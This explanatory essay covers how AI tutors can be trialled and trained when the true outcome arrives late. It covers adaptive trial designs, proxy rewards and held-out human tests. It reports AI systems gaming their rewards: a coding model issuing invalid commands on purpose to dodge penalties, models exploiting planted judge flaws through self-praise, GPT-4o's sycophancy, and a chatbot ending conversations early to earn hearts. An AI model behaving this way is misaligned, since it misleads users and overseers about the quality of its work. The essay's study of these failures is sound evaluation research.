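Suppose the developer has 16 tutors on the shortlist and 8,000 pupils for the trial. The simple plan is to give each tutor 500 pupils and pick the one with the highest average exam score. This plan assigns most of the pupils to tutors that soon look mediocre.

*Successive halving* assigns fewer pupils to the weaker candidates. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) describes the procedure, which Karnin and colleagues introduced in 2013. The developer splits the pupils equally between rounds, divides each round's pupils equally among the remaining candidates, and drops the worse half at the end of the round. Testing sixteen tutors takes four rounds, with 2,000 pupils in each round. The last column below shows the standard error of the gap between two tutors, using all their results so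 far.

| Round | Tutors left | New pupils per tutor | Total per tutor | Standard error of a gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 125 | 125 | 0.126 SD |
| 2 | 8 | 250 | 375 | 0.073 SD |
| 3 | 4 | 500 | 875 | 0.048 SD |
| 4 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,875 | 0.033 SD |
| Equal split | 16 | 500 | 500 | 0.063 SD |

Under successive halving, the last two tutors each end up with nearly four times as many pupils as under an equal split. Suppose the best tutor raises exam scores by 0.30 SD, the runner-up by 0.25 and the other fourteen by 0.10. By a rough calculation, the best tutor would be chosen 92% of the time with successive halving and 78% with an equal split. An equal split would need about 25,000 pupils to reach 92%.

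The main risk of successive halving is eliminating a good tutor early. If fifteen tutors are equally good and the sixteenth is 0.05 SD better, the first round eliminates the sixteenth about 30% of the time. Successive halving also compares the tutors only with each other, so the developer still needs a control arm to learn whether the winner beats ordinary study.

Close rivals make the choice hard, more than the number of candidates does. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, measure the difficulty *H* by adding up 1/gap² for every candidate other than the best, where the gap is how far it falls short of the best. In the example, the runner-up contributes 1/0.05² = 400, and the fourteen weaker tutors contribute 25 each, or 350 altogether. With *T* participants and *K* candidates, they prove that any method will,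 on at least one problem of a given difficulty, pick the wrong candidate with a probability of at least about:

exp(−*T* / (*H* × log *K*))

Some methods that eliminate candidates step by step reach this limit, and *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) notes that researchers have also proved successive halving to be almost optimal. A better way of dividing the pupils among the candidates would therefore not help much in the hardest cases.

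If the exam is a year later, though, four rounds take more than four years, while the equal split takes a little over one. Jamieson and Talwalkar were working on a problem where results come much sooner, choosing the settings for training a machine learning model. A half-trained model already has a measurable error rate, so they could drop bad settings early, and they typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times faster than with standard methods.

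The developer could likewise drop tutors based on a test after one month. Jamieson and Talwalkar's proof implies that this is safe if each tutor's early result differs from its final result by less than half the gap between the tutors' final results, because the early order is then the same as the final order. For two tutors with final effects of 0.30 and 0.20 SD, both early results would have to be within 0.05 SD of the final ones. That is a strict condition for a surrogate outcome, especially one that also contains sampling error.

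### Bandit methods and slow outcomes

The developer could update the assignment after every result instead of working in rounds. A *bandit method* assigns more participants to the options that have done well so far while continuing to try the others. In *Thompson sampling*, a common version, the probability that a new pupil gets a given tutor equals the current probability that this tutor is the best. If the results so far make tutor A 90% likely to be better than tutor B, each new pupil has a 90% chance of getting A.

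This is good for the pupils in the trial, but it slows the comparison. With a 90–10 split, measuring the gap between A and B to a given precision takes 2.8 times as many pupils as with an even split. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that a strategy for getting the most reward along the way isn't necessarily good at finding the best option.

A bandit method also needs results before it can adapt. If all 8,000 pupils start in September and sit the exam the following summer, the method has to assign them all before the first result arrives, so it splits them evenly. Spreading enrolment over three years helps, but a third of the pupils still enrol before any results exist.

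Delays can also differ between arms. *Covariate-Adjusted Response-Adaptive Design with Delayed Outcomes* (2025) gives the example of a trial that offered cash incentives to people with HIV. The outcome required a blood test, some participants missed appointments, and the length of the delay varied with sex and treatment. In a tutor trial, struggling pupils might put off the exam. If one tutor leaves more pupils struggling, its early results would come mainly from those who did well, and a bandit method would send it more pupils.

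*Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026) gives a more optimistic theoretical result. It proves that a design of this family keeps its large-sample properties when outcomes arrive late, and its simulations support this. The proof assumes that a participant's delay is unrelated to the outcome, so it does not cover pupils who postpone the exam because they are doing badly. It also describes what happens as a trial grows very large and the participants still waiting for results become a negligible share of the total, whereas in the September trial all participants are waiting.

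Developers can avoid waiting for the final outcome by assigning participants based on a faster measure, if they trust that measure. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4, a bandit method using practice scores would have shifted pupils from the textbook arm to the two AI arms, even though the textbook arm had the highest average exam score.

Recent adaptive experiments on AI systems mostly use outcomes that arrive within a day. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of producing daily messages to encourage physical activity, which were sent to 54 people over four weeks. Two used templates, chosen either at random or by a bandit method. In the other three, an LLM wrote the messages, either alone, with a record of past interactions, or with a bandit method choosing the motivational technique. Participants rated the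 LLM's messages much more helpful than the templates. Adding the bandit method to the LLM made no detectable difference to the ratings, but a study of 54 people could miss a modest benefit. A message that people find helpful also doesn't necessarily get them to exercise.

Without the bandit method, the LLM relied heavily on a single technique. The bandit method kept trying several, which gave the researchers evidence about all of them.

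LLMs pose a particular difficulty because the same prompt can produce a different message each time. *Generator-mediated* methods, described in *Generator-Mediated Bandits* (2025), account for this. The algorithm chooses how to prompt the LLM, but only the text the LLM then writes affects the person, so the method models the two steps separately. This could work well for an AI tutor that needs feedback only on whether a pupil attempts the next exercise.

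### Looking at the results before the trial ends

A developer who keeps the split fixed can still use fewer pupils by stopping early if a tutor clearly works or clearly doesn't. But repeated checks give more chances for a lucky result. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* reports that five evenly spaced checks, each using the ordinary 5% threshold, raise the overall false positive rate to 14.2%, and 100 checks raise it to 37.4%. The rate rises more slowly than it would for separate trials because each check includes all the data from the previous ones.

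*Group-sequential designs* fix this by using a stricter threshold at each planned look. The simplest designs use the same threshold every time. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson found that ten looks at 5% gave a false positive rate of nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at every look brought it back to 5%. Other designs use very strict thresholds at first and leave most of the 5% for the final look. The table shows the thresholds for three looks, in standard errors from zero, with the matching *p*-value in brackets. The threshold for a trial with a single look is 1.96.

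| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a third of the data | 2.29 (2.2%) | 3.47 (0.05%) | 3.00 (0.27%) |
| After two thirds | 2.29 (2.2%) | 2.45 (1.4%) | 3.00 (0.27%) |
| At the end | 2.29 (2.2%) | 2.00 (4.5%) | 1.98 (4.8%) |

Pocock's equal thresholds make early stopping more likely but require a larger trial if it runs to the end. With two looks and 90% power, the maximum size is 10% larger than for a trial with one look. On average, though, the trial uses 22% fewer participants if the program works as well as planned, and 8% more if it has no effect.

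School terms and slow recruitment make it hard to analyze the data exactly when planned. With an *alpha-spending function*, researchers decide in advance how much of the 5% false-positive risk they may use up by the time any given share of the data has arrived, then calculate the threshold at each analysis. They can analyze the data earlier or later than planned, provided that the results so far don't influence the timing.

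Stopping early also makes the winner's curse worse. If researchers plan a trial with 390 pupils per arm and first check the results after 130 per arm, the O'Brien–Fleming rule lets them stop then only if the estimated effect is at least 0.43 SD, more than twice a true effect of 0.20 SD.

*Always-valid tests* go further and let researchers check results as often and for as long as they like. They can be understood as a series of bets. A researcher starts with £1 and, before each new result, bets that the tutor works, at odds that would be fair if it had no effect. If it has no effect, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. The researcher can therefore declare success whenever the total reaches £20, with a false positive rate of no more than 5%. The drawback is that the estimated effect must be larger to count as a success. In one common version,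 the threshold is never less than about 3 standard errors from zero. With 390 pupils per arm, that means 0.22 SD instead of 0.14.

Researchers can use a less strict significance threshold if they require more than one significant result, as *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) proposes for online experiments with no fixed end. In a version with ten planned looks at the data, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, a useless program gets 0.25 significant looks on average. Its chance of getting five or more is at most 5%, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above 0.25. Requiring five significant looks out of ten therefore allows a threshold of 2.5% at each look. By the same reasoning, counting any single significant look as success would require a threshold of 0.5%.

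For the tutor, none of this saves many pupils unless they enrol over several years, because everyone in a one-year trial has already used the tutor by the time the first exam results arrive.

### False winners

Testing many candidates creates the same problem as looking many times. Suppose a developer tests 20 useless tutors in separate trials, and each trial has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. (With the usual two-sided test, half of the lucky results point towards harm, and the figure is 40%.)

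The standard correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tutors, the threshold for each falls from 5% to 0.25%, and detecting a gain of 0.2 SD then takes about 750 pupils per arm instead of 390.

A stricter threshold makes false successes rarer, but the winner's estimated effect is still too high. With 390 pupils per arm and 20 useless tutors, the best result will average 0.13 SD. The same inflation affects tutors that work, because the one with the highest result usually had some luck as well as merit. If true effects vary between tutors with a spread of τ, and each estimate has a standard error of *s*, the best guess is:

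true effect = average of all tutors + τ²/(τ² + *s*²) × (estimate − average of all tutors)

With 8,000 pupils split equally among 16 tutors, *s* is about 0.045 SD. If τ is 0.05, the winner will on average look 0.12 SD better than the average tutor but really be only about 0.07 SD better. The arithmetic is the same as for screening because a trial is also an imperfect measure of a tutor's quality. Here, the correlation between trial results and true quality is about 0.75.

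The formula requires a guess at τ. A more direct remedy is to test the winner against ordinary study with new pupils and estimate the effect from that trial alone. The luck that helped the tutor win the first time doesn't carry over, so the selection doesn't bias the new estimate. If all 20 tutors are useless, the chance that one wins and then passes the confirming trial is 64% × 5%, or about 3%.

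The developer should plan the confirming trial for a smaller effect than the one first reported. If the winner's measured effect was 0.25 SD but its true effect is 0.15 SD, the trial needs around 700 pupils per arm instead of 250.

### Platform trials

A *platform trial* tests several treatments against a shared control group, drops some as results come in and adds new ones without starting a new trial. With 390 pupils per arm, sharing one control group reduces the number of pupils needed to test sixteen tutors from 12,480 in separate trials to 6,630.

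RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, is the best-known example. It began enrolling patients in March 2020 and randomly assigned them to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several drugs. The group receiving usual care alone had twice as many patients as each drug group, which is sensible because every drug was compared with that group. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

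Within about three months, the trial had found that one drug worked and another didn't. Of 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, 22.9% died, compared with 25.7% of 4,321 patients given usual care. Of 1,561 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, 27.0% died, compared with 25.0% of 3,155 given usual care. The investigators stopped assigning patients to hydroxychloroquine and used the same hospitals, forms and staff to test other drugs.

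RECOVERY's investigators could act on the first results while patients were still arriving because they measured the outcome at 28 days. With a one-year outcome, they couldn't have reported any results before March 2021. StudentBench, which also added candidates to a running trial, had a fast outcome too.

A shared control arm also makes false successes more likely to occur together. If the control pupils happen to do badly, every tutor looks better than it is. With 20 useless tutors and arms of equal size, the chance of at least one false success is about 34%, compared with 64% in separate trials, but when it happens, an average of about three tutors pass. Several tutors beating the same control arm is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of wins in separate trials.

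Regulators accept trials that change as they go if researchers plan the changes in advance. The ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the body that coordinates drug regulators internationally, says such designs can speed up drug development without lowering scientific standards. Pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials* explains that the draft covers trials that drop treatments, and that researchers have to control the overall false positive rate. They also have to spend more time and money simulating the trial and rehearsing its decisions before the first patient enrols. Developers of tutors face no such rules, but if they write down in advance when they will drop a tutor, they are less likely to keep a favourite because of a lucky result.

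### Testing a new policy on old records

Sometimes a developer can estimate how a new version would perform without enrolling anyone. This works if an earlier version made some of its choices at random and recorded the probability of each.

Suppose last year's tutor responded to mistakes with either hints or worked examples. For each of 10,000 pupils, it picked one of these at random for the whole year, with an 80% chance of hints. The pupils have since sat the exam. The developer now wants to try a new policy that gives worked examples to weak pupils and hints to strong ones. These are invented results:

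| Pupils | Last year's response | Number | Passed the exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Hints | 4,000 | 40% |
| Weak | Worked examples | 1,000 | 55% |
| Strong | Hints | 4,000 | 80% |
| Strong | Worked examples | 1,000 | 75% |

The developer keeps the pupils who happened to get what the new policy would have given them, and weights each one to stand in for similar pupils who didn't:

estimate = average over all pupils of (probability under new policy / probability under old policy) × outcome

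Each weak pupil with worked examples gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, each strong pupil with hints gets 1/0.8 = 1.25, and everyone else gets 0. The estimated pass rate is (5 × 550 + 1.25 × 3,200) / 10,000 = 67.5%, compared with 61% under the old policy. Because the pupils have already sat the exam, the developer can estimate a year-long effect immediately.

The method requires *overlap*, which means that the old policy must sometimes have made each choice the new one might make for the same kind of pupil. If the old tutor never gave weak pupils worked examples, the records don't show how those pupils would do with them, and the formula divides by zero. Rare choices are nearly as bad. If only 1% of weak pupils had worked examples, the estimate for half the school would depend on 50 pupils, and the margin of error on the overall pass rate would be about ±7 points. The old choices must also have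 been random, for the same reason that a trial assigns people at random.

Most changes to an AI tutor fail the overlap condition. A new model writes sentences that the old one would almost never have written, and the probability ratios for each message multiply over a conversation. If a new version is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to write each of 20 messages, that conversation gets a weight of about 38. If it is 0.8 times as likely, the weight is about 0.01. The few conversations with large weights then dominate the average. Old records are more useful for choices from a short list, such as which exercise comes next or which of three fixed prompts the tutor uses. Developers who want to reuse their records later can have the tutor make some of these choices at random.

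Because each estimate takes so little effort, a developer can also test thousands of policies on the same records, but the highest estimate will be inflated, as it is whenever a winner is picked by its score. Choosing the policy with the records of half the pupils and estimating its effect with the records of the other half removes that inflation. A new trial is still needed if next year's pupils are different or the model behind the tutor has changed.

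## Training a program when the true check is rare

Choosing the best of several finished tutors takes one trial result for each, but training the chosen tutor further takes a score for every attempt the model makes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training at Meta with about 10,000 steps, a batch size of 128 and four candidate replies per prompt, or around five million replies to score. Human trials can't supply that many scores, so developers train on a proxy that is easy to measure, learn from how real users behave, or train on other tasks that a computer can check and hope the skill carries over.

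### Training on a proxy

The usual proxy is a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between two replies to predict which one they would prefer. An LLM judge with a rubric can also serve as the proxy.

Training puts more strain on a proxy than screening a fixed list of candidates does, because it produces new outputs and keeps moving towards whatever scores higher. Suppose an LLM judge gives higher scores to tutors with longer explanations. These numbers are invented:

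| Average explanation | Judge's score | Real gain in exam results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 words | 2 | 0.10 SD |
| 200 words | 4 | 0.16 SD |
| 300 words | 6 | 0.18 SD |
| 400 words | 8 | 0.16 SD |
| 600 words | 12 | 0 |

The judge's scores rise with exam gains only for explanations like those of the developer's existing tutors, which are 100 to 250 words long. Among those tutors the correlation is almost perfect, so the judge looks excellent. Training then lengthens the explanations to 600 words, where pupils gain nothing even though the score is three times what it was at 200 words.

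This is called *overoptimisation*, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to chart it in detail for language models. Enough human ratings would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller proxies on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its gold score. One method was *best-of-n*, which means generating *n* replies and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. With both, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the curve was:

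gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The parameter α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors cancel the gain. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve with *n* up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

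For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must grow as the outputs become less like those it was trained on. Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy equalled the truth plus independent, bell-shaped noise, the top scores would be partly due to luck, but a higher score would still mean a better reply on average. Extra training would then help less than the proxy score suggested, but it wouldn't do harm.

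More human data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified case in which the quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average improvement over the original model can't exceed:

σ × √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

*M* is the number of human comparisons, *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and *p* is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit the improvement because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* replies, and the developer can't do better than always picking the best of those. Even if every reply is relevant, the improvement is at most 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. In experiments with a much larger gold model than Gao and colleagues had, the square root of log *M* described the measured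 gains well.

The proof assumes that the developer chooses which replies to compare without knowing anything about their quality. It doesn't cover a developer who trains for a while, collects comparisons of the new outputs and trains again.

Training against an LLM judge with a rubric produces the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a small model learned to answer medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much also marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The stronger judge isn't ground truth either, but a constant bias couldn't explain these falls, because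 it would shift all of that judge's scores equally.

Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30% to 50% of the rubric at each step, so that no single shortcut earns a reward every time. With half the rubric ignored, the average score over the last 200 steps rose from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, but the peak scores hardly changed. The method therefore mostly helps developers who can't tell when to stop training, such as those who have to wait for a human trial.

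Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a judge to see how training exploits them. One version, for example, gave a bonus to answers that contained self-praise. The model learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight set-ups, starting between step 68 and step 478. This started sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, so a flaw that looks harmless at first may be exploited soonest.

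Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training with the ordinary judge raised it to 47.4. A second AI judge may also miss such damage. In another set-up, the self-praising model followed instructions much worse than the normally trained one (23.7 against 33.3) but scored slightly higher on a general benchmark marked by an AI judge (10.5 against 8.5).

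Given these results, a judge's average agreement with people is a weak guide to how reliable it will stay during training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the judge's accuracy among the best replies matters instead, because training moves the program toward those replies. A developer could check this accuracy by having people rate the replies that the judge scores highest, and repeating this as training proceeds.

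### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Approval from real users is also a proxy, as OpenAI found when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company completed the release on 25 April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

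Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style. But OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and hadn't explicitly asked the testers to look for it. It had to choose between the test results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update because users had responded well.

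The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about a day.

The A/B test may well have shown correctly that people liked the new version, but it couldn't show whether the replies were good for them. OpenAI normally includes thumbs-up ratings among the measures in its A/B tests, so part of the test repeated what training had just rewarded. A test is a better safeguard if it measures something that training didn't optimise. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the new reward contributed, because OpenAI's account gives no figures.

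OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to blocking a release over problems with the model's behavior even when the A/B results look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is sensible but much harder to measure than a click.

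### Learning from people who use the product

A developer can make learning from users a continuous process. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the coding company Cursor does this with Composer, its coding model:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor records how they respond.
2. Software turns those responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model.
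4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become clearly worse.
5. The new version goes out to users, and the loop starts again.

One round takes about five hours. The data have to be fresh because records from an old version show how users reacted to suggestions that the new version may no longer make. In an earlier loop at Cursor, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

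This approach is attractive because it uses real users instead of simulated ones. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The gains are modest and were reported without margins of error.

The loop also rewarded bad behavior. At first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model could avoid a penalty on a hard task by deliberately giving an invalid one. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with and that each attempt serves as a bug report, but this is true only when somebody notices the cheating. Cursor's own monitoring caught the drop in edits, while GPT-4o's users mostly seemed pleased.

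Meta's experiment gives the clearest numbers on what happens when a chatbot is trained to optimise a user signal. Users of Meta's chatbot can give a message a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these reactions. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not directly trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. The researchers then trained two new versions partly on that score and randomly assigned users to one of these or to a baseline.

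| Version | Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reward model raised Love reactions, as intended. But users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so training also made the chatbot quicker to say goodbye. In some conversations, the aggressive version said goodbye in almost every message. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which would be a serious fault in a tutor. The statistical test treated every message as independent although Meta assigned versions by user, so the true margins of error are probably wider than the reported ones (19% to 37% for the aggressive version).

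Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They observed that link in ordinary use, before training had changed what people gave Love reactions to. They also warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to model.

Whether these loops can learn from an outcome depends on how soon it arrives. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. As its agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects feedback to arrive later but be clearer, because users will be judging finished work. A bug could surface months after the update that caused it.

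The tutor could be updated in a five-hour loop, based on whether a pupil tries the next exercise, returns the next day or passes a short quiz. It would go through about 1,750 versions before the first exam results arrived a year later. Each pupil would have used many of those versions, so nobody could tell which changes had improved the results. To measure a version's effect on exam results, the developer would have to run an ordinary trial alongside the loop, keeping that version unchanged for a randomly chosen group of pupils.

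### Learning from a few expensive failures

Some training methods are designed to learn more from each costly check. In *BaNEL*, Lee, Amos and Fanti (2025) consider tasks where nearly every attempt fails and each check is expensive or risky, as in drug trials. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot improve the program if every attempt scores zero, because there are no successes to reinforce.

BaNEL trains a second model on the failed attempts to learn what failures look like. The main model then generates more attempts than the developer can check. BaNEL compares each attempt's likelihood under the main model with its likelihood under the failure model, and discards the attempts that look most like past failures. Only the rest go to the expensive check. The main model also trains on them, and the cycle repeats.

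In one test of BaNEL, where the goal was to find sums that another model would get wrong, the share of successful attempts rose from 0.04% to 11% on average. On six hard mathematics questions, with up to 7,680 checks each, BaNEL beat the strongest rival method on four, roughly matched it with a sixth of the checks on another, and lost on one. However, BaNEL's success rate peaks partway through training and then falls, and a developer who has seen no successes can't tell when to stop.

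BaNEL is a poor fit for tutors because running thousands of human trials isn't feasible. It also assumes that a check gives a clear pass or fail, whereas a trial gives an uncertain estimate. And a model of failures can't show which of several working tutors helps most.

### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

The third approach is to train a general model on mathematics, code and other tasks that a computer can check, and then use it as a tutor. Developers can produce such tasks in bulk. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. In some of them, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model must rebuild it so that the tests pass. Cursor reported unexpected reward hacking even when tests provided the reward.

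Verifier's law says that AI learns tasks more easily when they are easier to check (*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*). If that is right, tutoring should lag behind coding, though researchers disagree about how far. Some expect tasks that are merely expensive to check to be automated much sooner than other tasks that people call hard to verify. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the more difficult kind as "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is estimating how likely a new AI agent is to be scheming against its developers. An exam a year away is a slow and costly measure of tutoring, but a clear one. A tutor's developer can pay for some exam results and use them to find out where the proxy is wrong. Paying for more human opinions on a fuzzy task may only repeat the same mistake.

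Others think long feedback loops will hold AI back even where the outcome is clear. Their usual example is research taste, the ability to pick ideas that turn out to matter. Peer reviewers often can't tell which ideas those are, and it may take years to find out. On this view, AI will struggle with long tasks unless someone can check intermediate results, and AI judges or simulations won't be an adequate substitute.

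Some evidence suggests that programs can learn useful skills without a trial at every training step. For example, the StudentBench tutors matched human tutors over an hour. But the underlying models had also learned from human writing, so training on checkable tasks can't explain all of their skill.

Progress can also be hard to see. In the comparison of 12 models on one research task mentioned earlier, nearly every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, but the models had been meeting more of the task's 14 listed requirements since GPT-3.5. Failure on a difficult task is therefore weak evidence that models aren't getting better at it. The comparison used a single, code-heavy task with a checkable result, though, so it may reveal little about tasks whose outcome arrives a year later.

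LLMs also give useful feedback on writing, even though such feedback is hard to score by computer. This is weaker evidence that skills carry over than people sometimes suggest, because a writer can usually tell within minutes whether a comment helps.

The sceptics can point to cases where success on checkable tasks didn't carry over to closely related ones. METR found that maintainers would not have accepted many patches that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark. In trials by Active Site and by Bean and colleagues, people got far less help from the models than the models' test scores suggested. But these cases don't rule out improvement from further training on checkable tasks.

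Researchers could test this directly by taking two copies of a model, training one further on checkable tasks, and randomly assigning pupils to use one or the other as a tutor. If the extra training made only a small difference to exam scores, detecting it would take thousands of pupils. Without such a trial, the tutoring evidence fits either view.

### Keeping some human trials out of training

However a developer trains the tutor, its real effect is unknown until people use it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that developers must evaluate the final system with *held-out* human judgments, meaning judgments not used in training. For a tutor, that means a human trial whose results are never used to set the rewards.

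After each round of training, the developer can freeze the new version and randomly assign new pupils to it, to the previous version or to ordinary study. Comparing the new version with the previous one shows whether the latest round helped. The trial should measure something that training didn't reward, such as results on a quiz taken without AI. If the judge's score rose but the quiz results fell, the developer should return to the previous version.

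A small trial can detect a large drop in performance but not a small one. If the share of pupils passing the quiz fell from 67.5% to 46%, as the science score did in Yang and colleagues' experiment, a trial would need about 80 pupils per arm to detect it. If the share fell from 31.2% to 28%, as the medical score did, the trial would need about 3,200 per arm.

Developers can also use new human results to retrain the proxy, provided that they set aside separate results for the test. Gao and colleagues estimate what this adds. If the developer splits the same total amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds and trains a new proxy on fresh feedback for each one, the final gold score rises by:

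β × *d* × log *k*

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expect it to break down if the rounds become too short. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining on new feedback slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

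Held-out trials lose some of their value if the developer keeps acting on their results. After ten rounds, the developer will have kept some small changes that happen to suit the quiz, so the final version needs a trial with different questions as well as new pupils. The developer can also follow the pupils from every round until their exam a year later. If the quiz gains keep growing from one version to the next while the exam gains don't, the quiz has become a target too, and the developer needs a new test.

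## Deciding whether a trial is worth running, and what to do when it cannot be run

A trial is worth its cost only if its result could change a decision. If an education ministry will buy an AI tutor regardless of the result, it gains nothing by running the trial. Economists call the expected gain from a better-informed decision the *value of information*. They can estimate it before the trial starts and compare it with the trial's cost.

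### What a trial's result is worth

Suppose the tutor would leave the country $10 million better off if it works, and $8 million worse off in fees and wasted lessons if it doesn't. The ministry thinks it has a 60% chance of working. Buying it untested is worth, on average:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = $2.8 million

If the ministry knew the truth, it would buy only a tutor that works, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = $6 million on average. Perfect knowledge therefore adds $3.2 million, so no trial can be worth more than that.

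Real trials sometimes give the wrong answer. With 80% power and a 5% chance that a useless tutor passes, buying only after a success is worth:

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 8 = $4.64 million

The trial saves $3.04 million by preventing most bad purchases and loses $1.2 million by rejecting a fifth of the good ones, so it adds $1.84 million before its own cost. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls this amount the *expected value of sample information*, and what remains after paying for the study the *expected net benefit of sampling*. If the trial costs $2 million, the expected net benefit is −$0.16 million, so the ministry should buy the tutor without a trial.

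A larger possible loss reverses this, up to a point:

| Loss if the tutor fails | Best choice without a trial | Value of the trial | Value minus its $2 million cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 million | Buy | 0 | −$2 million |
| $8 million | Buy | $1.84 million | −$0.16 million |
| $20 million | Don't buy | $4.4 million | +$2.4 million |
| $100 million | Don't buy | $2.8 million | +$0.8 million |
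| $300 million | Don't buy | 0 | −$2 million |

If the possible loss were $3 million, the ministry would buy the tutor even after a failed trial, because a 24% chance that it works would still justify the purchase. If the possible loss were $300 million, the ministry wouldn't buy the tutor even after a successful trial, because the remaining 4% chance that it doesn't work would be too high. The ministry would then need a trial with a stricter threshold.

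The calculation also depends on whose losses count. If a developer would lose $8 million and pupils would lose the equivalent of another $12 million, the trial is a bad investment for the developer but a good one for society.

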